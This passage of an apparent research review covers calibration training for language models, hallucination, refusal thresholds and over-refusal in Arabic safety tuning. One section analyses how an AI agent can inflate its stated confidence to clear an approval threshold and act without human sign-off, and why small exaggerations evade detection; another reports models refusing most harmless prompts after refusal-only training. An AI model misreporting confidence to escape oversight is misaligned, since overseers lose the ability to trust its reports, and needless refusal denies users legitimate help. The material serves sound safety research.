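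Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the instruction to discuss uncertainty. Adding that instruction to the model trained only for correctness lowered its HotpotQA ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the discussion from the RLCR model raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113.

### When the model rarely expresses doubt

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence levels that the model tries. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses before being trained to state accurate confidence. Training one of them, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR lowered ECE but did not raise AUROC. The trained model solved 39.1% fewer problems on one maths test than on an easier one, but its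 average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The update for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model uses it. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model says "95%" in 99 of 100 attempts and "50%" in the other. The push towards "50%" is then about 25 times weaker than if the model used both values equally often.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 answers to each question and gives each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own correctness (100% if right, 0% if wrong). At a success rate of 60%, right answers get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%, so the average target across all answers is still 60%. The model learns confidence from all the answers but reasoning only from the right ones. Starting from CalibSFT improved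 calibration and AUROC in five reinforcement-learning methods, with similar accuracy.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, ask the model for its confidence before and after it solves a problem, because the attempt gives more information about whether the answer is right. The target for the first confidence is the share of the model's attempts at the question that succeed, and the target for the second is whether this particular answer is right. Training penalizes the squared difference between each confidence and its target, and also rewards correct answers.

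They retrained simplified versions of earlier methods under the same conditions. These are results for the confidence stated after reasoning:

| Model and training | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC | GPQA ECE | TriviaQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, correctness only | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.609 | 0.317 |
| 7B, RLCR | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.149 | 0.161 |
| 7B, CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.093 | 0.082 |
| 30B, correctness only | 0.162 | 0.528 | 0.400 | 0.418 |
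| 30B, RLCR | 0.029 | 0.807 | 0.130 | 0.144 |
| 30B, CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.797 | 0.025 | 0.111 |

CALIBER's advantage is clearest on GPQA and TriviaQA, which fall outside the maths that all the models were trained on. The maths results are probably somewhat inflated for every method, because the researchers used the same maths test to choose which version of each model to report. Another method reached an ECE of 0.023 in the larger model, but its AUROC was 0.508, so its confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

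When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, ECE was higher on all three unfamiliar datasets at both model sizes, which supports their explanation. But it was slightly lower on maths for the smaller model. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses two stated confidences, one from the reasoning and one from the prediction.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Training can also correct the confidence implied by a model's token probabilities. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) measure confidence as the average log-probability per token of the whole response. They found that as GRPO raised accuracy, this measure became worse at ranking right responses above wrong ones to the same question.

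They trace this to how GRPO treats pairs of responses. If $\ell$ is a response's average log-probability per token, the GRPO update is approximately equivalent to increasing the average gap $\ell_{\text{right}} - \ell_{\text{wrong}}$. But a larger average gap doesn't guarantee a better ranking. Suppose two pairs both have a gap of 0.1, and an update changes the gaps to −0.3 and 0.7. The average gap doubles to 0.2, but the model now ranks the wrong response higher in one pair.

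Their method, CAPO, replaces the gap with a logistic loss:

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-(\ell_{\text{right}} - \ell_{\text{wrong}})/\tau}\big)$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, the total loss in the example rises from 1.20 to 1.26, so the same update counts as harmful under CAPO. The method gives most weight to pairs ranked in the wrong order and little to those ranked correctly by a wide margin. It also skips correct responses to which the starting model assigns very low probability, since they may be lucky guesses, and incorrect ones to which it assigns very high probability, since they may be nearly correct.

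On the AIME 2025 competition, CAPO raised the chance of ranking a correct response above an incorrect one from 0.63 under GRPO to 0.78 in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 0.54 to 0.79 in a 7-billion-parameter one. The proof shows that GRPO isn't guaranteed to improve the ranking, but it doesn't show that GRPO must make it worse. CAPO doesn't produce a probability that a response is correct, so it can help in choosing between responses but not in judging how far to trust one.

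### What happened to accuracy

Calibration rewards mostly kept accuracy close to what the correctness reward achieved, with some losses on unfamiliar tasks:

| Method | Test | Correctness reward only | With calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, trained on HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0 | 62.1 |
| RLCR, trained on HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9 | 56.2 |
| RLCR, trained on maths | Maths | 72.9 | 72.7 |
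| RLCR, trained on maths | Five other datasets | 52.5 | 50.9 |
| RLCR after an SFT warm-up | Five other datasets | 52.5 | 43.8 |
| CALIBER, 7B | Maths | 78.9 | 78.0 |
| CALIBER, 30B | Maths | 83.3 | 81.7 |
| CALIBER, 30B | GPQA | 59.9 | 58.0 |
| RLCR, 30B | GPQA | 59.9 | 42.8 |

The first five rows come from Damani and colleagues and the rest from Finlay and colleagues. The SFT warm-up, which used just 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty, gave the best calibration of the maths-trained models but lowered scores on other subjects by almost nine points. Damani and colleagues tentatively attribute this drop to forgetting. The 17-point loss on GPQA is harder to explain, since the same RLCR model lost only about one point on TriviaQA.

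CAPO's accuracy was similar to GRPO's or better. The gains were larger when the researchers sampled several responses and used confidence to choose among them. With this method, CAPO scored 38.3% on two years of AIME problems, compared with 33.3% for GRPO, a difference of three problems out of 60. Damani and colleagues also found that weighting votes by RLCR's stated confidence beat an ordinary majority vote. Better confidence estimates can therefore make a system more accurate even if the model's single answers don't improve.

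### Weak signals in long answers

A biography may contain dozens of claims, some much more doubtful than others, so one confidence for the whole answer isn't very useful. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct state a confidence for every claim. They argue that adding a Brier term to GRPO works badly in this setting. GRPO compares whole answers, which differ mainly in their claims, so the reward reflects the choice of claims much more than the accuracy of the confidences. High confidence also became a safe default as the model learned to make more correct claims, and about 95% of its stated confidences were above 0.9.

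Their solution is to calibrate with DPO first. Another model takes an answer and corrects its confidences while leaving the claims alone, and DPO trains on the corrected and uncorrected versions as a pair. A final stage of GRPO then rewards correct claims without updating the tokens that express confidence. On the FactBench test, the methods compare as follows:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
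|---|---|---|---|
| Before calibration training | 78.1 | 0.157 | 0.605 |
| GRPO for correctness and calibration together | 83.9 | 0.143 | 0.621 |
| GRPO for calibration only | 78.5 | 0.136 | 0.602 |
| DPO for calibration | 82.5 | 0.159 | 0.648 |
| DPO, then GRPO for correctness | 84.4 | 0.136 | 0.667 |

DPO clearly improved the ranking of claims, but not ECE, and an AUROC of 0.667 is modest. The combined reward may also have been a poor test of RLCR's approach. It gives every claim one point, then subtracts the Brier penalty and a fixed amount, which was 0.6 in the main experiments. A false claim with a confidence of 0 would therefore earn 0.4, so the model could gain by adding false claims and marking them as doubtful.

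### Words and token probabilities

Another objection is that RLCR calibrates only the confidence a model states, not the probabilities with which it samples its answers. A model could learn to write "60%" and still give the same answer in every sample.

This may not matter to a user, because stated confidence is useful if it predicts errors. It matters more for the alignment tax on prediction. Damani and colleagues measured accuracy and the quality of stated confidence, but not log loss on ordinary text, and their reward does not directly encourage better prediction of such text. CAPO and the reward in *Narrow Decision Models* act on the model's own probabilities, but only for its responses to the training questions.

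### When confidence decides whether the model may act

RLCR makes honesty the best policy only if the stated confidence has no other consequences for the reward. That stops being true if a coding agent, for instance, may change a file without asking whenever it reports at least 90% confidence, and earns a reward for completing the task. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, write the reward in such cases as

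$$-w_C\,(q-p)^2 + w_A\,R\,a(q)$$

where $a(q)$ is the chance of approval at confidence $q$, $R$ is the reward for the task, and $w_C$ and $w_A$ are the weights on calibration and on acting alone. If approval requires a confidence of at least $q_0$, a model with a lower true chance gains by reporting $q_0$ whenever

$$w_A R > w_C\,(q_0 - p)^2$$

With $w_C = 1$, $w_A R = 0.04$ and a threshold of 90%, every model with a true chance between 70% and 90% maximizes its reward by reporting exactly 90%. More gradual approval rules also reward exaggeration. Small exaggerations are hard to catch because the number of outcomes needed to detect one grows with the inverse square of its size, so detecting a 2-point exaggeration takes about 100 times as many outcomes as detecting a 20-point one.

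Lovén and colleagues conclude that if a model's confidence in some of its best actions is below the threshold, it can't always choose the most useful action, report its confidence accurately and act without approval. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since an honest report below the threshold doesn't get approval. Their condition for exaggeration is more informative because it shows how large the incentive must be for a model to overstate its confidence. Their experiments support the predicted exaggeration, but the researchers selected among sampled answers and didn't train a model with this reward.

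An overseer who knows about the incentive can adjust the threshold to compensate. In the example, a threshold of 90% lets through exactly the actions with a true chance of at least 70%, so it works well if 70% is the real requirement. But if the real requirement is 90%, the threshold would have to be 110%, which is impossible. Raising the weight on calibration or lowering the reward for acting alone would help.

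The paper also proposes two changes to the system. The first requires the model to report its confidence honestly and hand over any task where that confidence is below the threshold. This needs a way to enforce the rule and someone competent to take over. In the second, a separate critic reports the confidence and is rewarded only for calibration, which removes the incentive to exaggerate. But the critic has to estimate the model's chances of success about as well as the model can, and errors near the threshold would still let some unsafe actions through.

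## Whether better calibration makes a model safer

The hope that one training objective could improve both safety and language modelling rests on an argument in four steps:

1. Post-training makes models overconfident.
2. Correcting the overconfidence lowers their log loss.
3. A model with accurate confidence behaves more safely.
4. One objective can therefore make a model safer and better at predicting text.

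Most of the doubt concerns the third step, because the first two say nothing about safety.

### Overconfidence and log loss

Post-training usually makes a model's calibration worse. He et al. found a higher calibration error in every aligned model they tested than in its base model, regardless of size. Hu et al. found that Gemma 3 models' average confidence on the science test GPQA rose from about 40% to over 90% after post-training, with no matching gain in accuracy. But suitable fine-tuning data can repair calibration, and these comparisons don't isolate the effect of learning to refuse.

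The second step follows from the link between calibration and log loss. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues apply that link to sets of texts in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). If a model gives a set of texts a total probability of $q$ but texts from that set occur with frequency $p$, rescaling their probabilities lowers the log loss. When $q$ is 90% and $p$ is 80%, the best rescaling lowers the loss by 0.044 per text.

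Better calibration only makes a model safer if the correction changes the probabilities the model gives to text, and many corrections don't. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) used the entropy of an aligned model's tokens to measure its confidence on 790 questions. Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts a score into a probability, cut the calibration error from 0.182 to 0.021 but left the model's token probabilities and log loss unchanged. The new confidence figures weren't very informative either. Their Brier score was 0.247, while answering "50%" every time would score 0.25.

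Even a correction to the token probabilities may affect very little text. If recalibration cuts the log loss on a one-token answer from 1.39 to 0.61, as in the earlier yes-or-no example, the average loss per token over a 100-token passage falls by less than 0.01.

### Confidence that an answer is right

Accurate confidence can prevent harm when it helps people notice errors. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense mention invented court decisions and wrong drug doses, which models present with the same assurance as correct answers. They add that automated systems often use confidence to decide whether to act, ask the user or stop.

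However, a model may still give an answer that it estimates is probably incorrect. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit at best. Such tests encourage guessing, as a right-or-wrong training reward does, because even a perfectly calibrated model would score best by guessing.

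Their later paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tests how this scoring discourages a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, a model writes two answers, checks whether they agree, and abstains if they don't. Four leading models from late 2025 answered 4,326 factual questions from the SimpleQA test. The error rates below follow from the paper's scores with and without a penalty for mistakes.

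| Model | Right, alone | Right, with check | Wrong, alone | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but every model would rank lower for using it on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt. When they did, the models abstained more as the penalty for mistakes rose, though not nearly enough. With penalties equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points per mistake, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than never answering. This is good evidence that overconfidence causes avoidable errors, and that models need both better-calibrated confidence and an incentive to act on it.

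Calibration training can also make answers more accurate. When Liu and Wang used DPO to calibrate a model's confidence in its claims, the share of correct claims on a test of writing biographies rose from 49.2% to 64.7%, and the calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.20. But accuracy and calibration don't always improve together. The lowest calibration error on that test, 0.12, belonged to the original model, which got only 45.7% of its claims right. (Its confidence came from token probabilities, while the trained model stated its own.)

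### Why good predictors invent facts

Some researchers argue that calibration *causes* false statements. Kalai and Vempala first made this case in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which adds that post-training reduces hallucination at the cost of calibration. In the 2025 version, Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. They prove that

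$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here the misclassification rate is how often the model's probabilities fail to separate valid texts from errors in an equal mixture of both. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous texts. For a birthday there are two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny. $\delta$ is the absolute gap between $q$ and $p$ for the set of texts the model considers likely.

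Pretraining pushes the calibration error $\delta$ towards zero. A well-trained base model must therefore make errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, even if its training data contains no errors. The share of these facts that appear only once in the data indicates how many others are missing from it. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

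A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it has a large $\delta$ and predicts text badly. Suppose 80% of texts about a person's birthday give the date and 20% state that it is unknown. A model whose training data lacked the date minimises its log loss by spreading 80% of its probability evenly over 365 days. Its log loss is 5.2, and it generates a wrong date about 80% of the time. An assistant that gives the dates a combined probability of only 1% almost never generates a wrong one, but its log loss on the same texts is 8.4.

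Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, made models hallucinate less by deliberately worsening their calibration. They repeated as little as 5% of the training examples, so that the models put too much probability on those facts. This reduced invented facts by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight settings. Miscalibration lowers the minimum error rate set by the theorem, but that doesn't guarantee fewer errors, because a badly calibrated model can still be wrong all the time.

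These results contradict the third step only if "calibrated" means that a model's output matches the statistics of text. The *Nature* paper uses this meaning when it says that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated". A model can still be calibrated about whether its answers are right. In the birthday example, the predictor gives its best guess a probability of 0.2%. An assistant needs that information to know when to abstain, but once it abstains, its output no longer resembles the text it learned from. Good calibration can therefore help a model avoid false statements, even though avoiding them makes it a worse predictor of text.

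### Refusal as a decision about risk

Correct instructions for making a poison are more dangerous than wrong ones, so a high probability that an answer is correct doesn't mean a model should give it. For refusals, the relevant probability is the chance $h$ that answering a request will lead to harm.

Suppose helping with a harmless request is worth 1, helping with a harmful one costs 5, and refusing is worth 0. The expected value of answering is

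$$(1-h) - 5h = 1 - 6h$$

Suppose a harmless answer has a value of 1, a harmful answer has a value of $-c$, and a refusal has a value of 0. The model should refuse when the probability of harm, $h$, exceeds $1/(1+c)$, which is one in six when $c = 5$. At that threshold, a model that estimates a 10% risk as 30% refuses a request that was worth 0.4 on average to answer, while one that estimates a 30% risk as 10% gives an answer with an average value of −0.8.

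Calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for good decisions here. Take 1,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful:

| Estimated chance of harm | Calibrated? | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every request | Yes | 100 | 0 | 400 |
| 30% for every request | No | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| 45% for 200 requests, 1.25% for 800 | Yes | 10 | 110 | 740 |
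| 99% for the same 200, 0% for the other 800 | No | 10 | 110 | 740 |

The first model is perfectly calibrated and answers every harmful request. The last two make identical decisions, although only one is calibrated. With a single fixed threshold, each decision depends only on whether the risk estimate falls above or below it. If a model's estimates are always three times too high, a developer can triple the threshold to compensate.

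Calibration becomes more useful when the stakes vary. If the harm assigned to the worst outcome is 99 instead of 5, the threshold falls to 1%, and a model with accurate estimates can apply the new threshold without further training. People have to assign the harm values, since calibration cannot determine how bad an outcome is.

Calibration is an average over some population of requests, so a model's risk estimates can be accurate for ordinary users but badly wrong for the requests that matter most for safety. An attacker can search for requests whose risk the model underestimates.

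A model may also recognise harm and comply anyway, as the Qwen models did after reasoning training. Better estimates of harm wouldn't have helped much there, because the models weren't acting on the estimates they already had.

### Choosing a balance in Arabic models

*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) measures how often five models that can write Arabic refuse 1,254 harmful prompts and 10,823 harmless ones, all written by people. In the paper, "calibration" means choosing a threshold or a balance between the two refusal rates, not matching confidence to outcomes.

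When the researchers trained the models only on refusals, the models soon refused almost everything. Three of the five refused over 80% of harmless prompts by the tenth training step, and the other two did by the thirtieth. Adding helpful examples restored some selectivity. For each model, the researchers chose the version that refused the fewest harmless prompts while still refusing at least 90% of harmful ones. They then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), using pairs in which a helpful answer to a harmless prompt was preferred to a refusal.

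| Model | Harmless refused, at start | Harmful refused, at start | Harmless refused, SFT | Harmful refused, SFT | Harmless refused, SFT + DPO | Harmful refused, SFT + DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4% | 86.2% | 16.5% | 92.3% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| Fanar 9B | 28.8% | 74.7% | 14.0% | 90.0% | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6% | 79.6% | 22.0% | 92.8% | 31.3% | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5% | 71.1% | 22.6% | 92.8% | 17.9% | 86.1% |
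| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3% | 69.9% | 18.6% | 92.4% | 13.7% | 89.5% |

After SFT, ALLaM and Fanar, which had initially refused harmless prompts most often, refused more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones. The other three models refused more of both. DPO made three models more permissive and Llama stricter.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. With the penalties from the earlier example, the original Qwen 7B is the best of its three versions if fewer than about 5% of requests are harmful. The DPO version is best between 5% and 25%, and the SFT version is best above 25%. This calculation counts every non-refusal to a harmful prompt as harmful, which is too strict. Annotators judged 25 of 44 such answers to be harmful or enabling, and the rest were partial refusals, confused replies or safe redirections. Lowering the penalty per answer to account for this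 would raise both cut-offs.

Raising the required refusal rate on harmful prompts from 90% to 95% increased the refusal rate on harmless prompts by 8 to 23 percentage points. No tested version of Fanar met the 95% requirement.

The models' activations contained better information about harm than their refusals showed. A single direction in each model separated harmful from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.96, but the scores were on different scales, so each model needed its own threshold. A threshold that works on one kind of text may also fail on another. The original Qwen 3B refused only 23% of harmful prompts in Arabizi (Arabic written in Latin letters), the chosen SFT version refused 35%, and no model reached 90%. Calibrated estimates of harm would have the same problem if their training data contained no Arabizi.

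*VSCBench* (2025) uses "safety calibration" in a similar sense, for models that read images as well as text. Showing Gemini one worked example raised its score on unsafe inputs about pornography from 6.3% to 71.2%, while its score on safe inputs fell by only 2.7%. But all except one of the methods had an alignment tax, lowering accuracy on two ordinary tests.

### Calibrated models that are less safe

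Base models are a counterexample to the third step. They are usually well calibrated, yet the Llama 3 8B base model fulfilled half of the harmful requests in HarmBench before it had any safety training.

Hu and colleagues' merged models allow a more gradual comparison. These are their results for Gemma-3-12B, where $\lambda = 0$ is the base model and $\lambda = 1$ is the post-trained one. A higher ToxiGen score means less toxicity, and a higher WMDP score means more knowledge of dangerous subjects.

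| $\lambda$ | Calibration error on MMLU-Pro | ToxiGen | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.024 | 43.2 | 56.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.265 | 43.3 | 58.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.352 | 54.6 | 58.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.430 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| 1 | 0.533 | 86.4 | 56.4 |

Moving the model a tenth of the way back to its base model recovered a fifth of the lost calibration but lost two thirds of the ToxiGen improvement. At the midpoint, the model had recovered about half of the lost calibration, and the ToxiGen improvement was gone. Qwen2.5-7B lost its whole improvement in the first tenth, when its score fell from 82.8 to 58.1, slightly below its base model's 60.3.

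Hu and colleagues argue that a merged model is at least as safe as its base model, which anyone can already download. Qwen's results don't quite support this, since all nine merged versions scored one to three points below the base model. A merged model also follows instructions better than a base model, which could make it more useful to someone with bad intentions.

The ToxiGen scores may reflect how well the models recognise toxic text rather than how toxic their own writing is. The LM Evaluation Harness, the software Hu and colleagues used, normally runs ToxiGen as a yes-or-no question about whether a statement is hateful. Gemma's score stays at 43.2 from $\lambda = 0$ to $0.3$, which would be strange if the test measured freely written text. Gemma may have given the same answer every time.

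Merging shows that a model can recover calibration on exam questions while scoring much worse on a safety test. But merging also undoes safety training, so it doesn't test how a calibration objective would affect a model that kept that training.

### Whether one objective can do both

No published experiment seems to have measured safety, calibration and perplexity on held-out text in the same models. Hu and colleagues measured safety and calibration. The toxicity experiments with DPO and activation editing measured safety and log loss, but not calibration. The main tests of calibration-aware fine-tuning by Xiao and colleagues measured neither safety nor perplexity. Developers could fill this gap most easily, because they already report safety tests and could add calibration and perplexity to them.

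A method that trains directly on perplexity might seem the best candidate for a joint gain. Klein and Nabi (2024), in *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation*, used a language model to write polite and toxic paraphrases of the same sentences. Their training maximises

$$J = \frac{\sum_{\text{polite}} e^{-|\phi(x) - c|}}{\sum_{\text{polite}} e^{-|\phi(x) - c|} + \alpha \sum_{\text{toxic}} e^{-|\phi(x) - c|}}$$

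where $\phi(x)$ is the perplexity of a sentence, $c$ is the average perplexity of the polite versions, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the toxic ones. They tested the method on 7-billion-parameter Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral models, and report much less toxic output with good performance on common-sense and reading tests.

Klein and Nabi say that the objective lowers the perplexity of polite text, but the formula doesn't require this because it depends only on distances from $c$. If two polite sentences have perplexities of 10 and 12 and a toxic one has 15, adding 20 to all three leaves $J$ unchanged, although the model has become much worse at predicting every sentence. The objective also doesn't require toxic text to be less likely than polite text, since a toxic sentence with a perplexity of 7 would give the same $J$ as one with 15. Their results show that the method can reduce toxicity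 in practice, but they would need a separate test on ordinary text to show a gain in language modelling.

A joint gain is most plausible under these conditions:

- The model's token probabilities are too sharp on ordinary text, so that recalibration can lower its log loss there.
- Its safety failures come from misjudging probabilities, as when it states a doubtful fact with certainty or overestimates the risk of a harmless question.
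- The training data includes harmful and harmless requests with reliable labels, since exam questions teach a model nothing about harm.
- A separate rule, with explicit costs, turns the model's estimates into decisions.

One design would meet the last two conditions with ordinary log loss. Developers could add a label such as "harmful" or "harmless" after each request in the training text. The model would then minimise its loss by giving each label its true probability, and the system could compare that probability with a threshold before answering. Such a model might be safer than an existing chat model and also better at predicting text. On ordinary text, though, it could at best roughly match its base model, because pretraining already minimises that loss.
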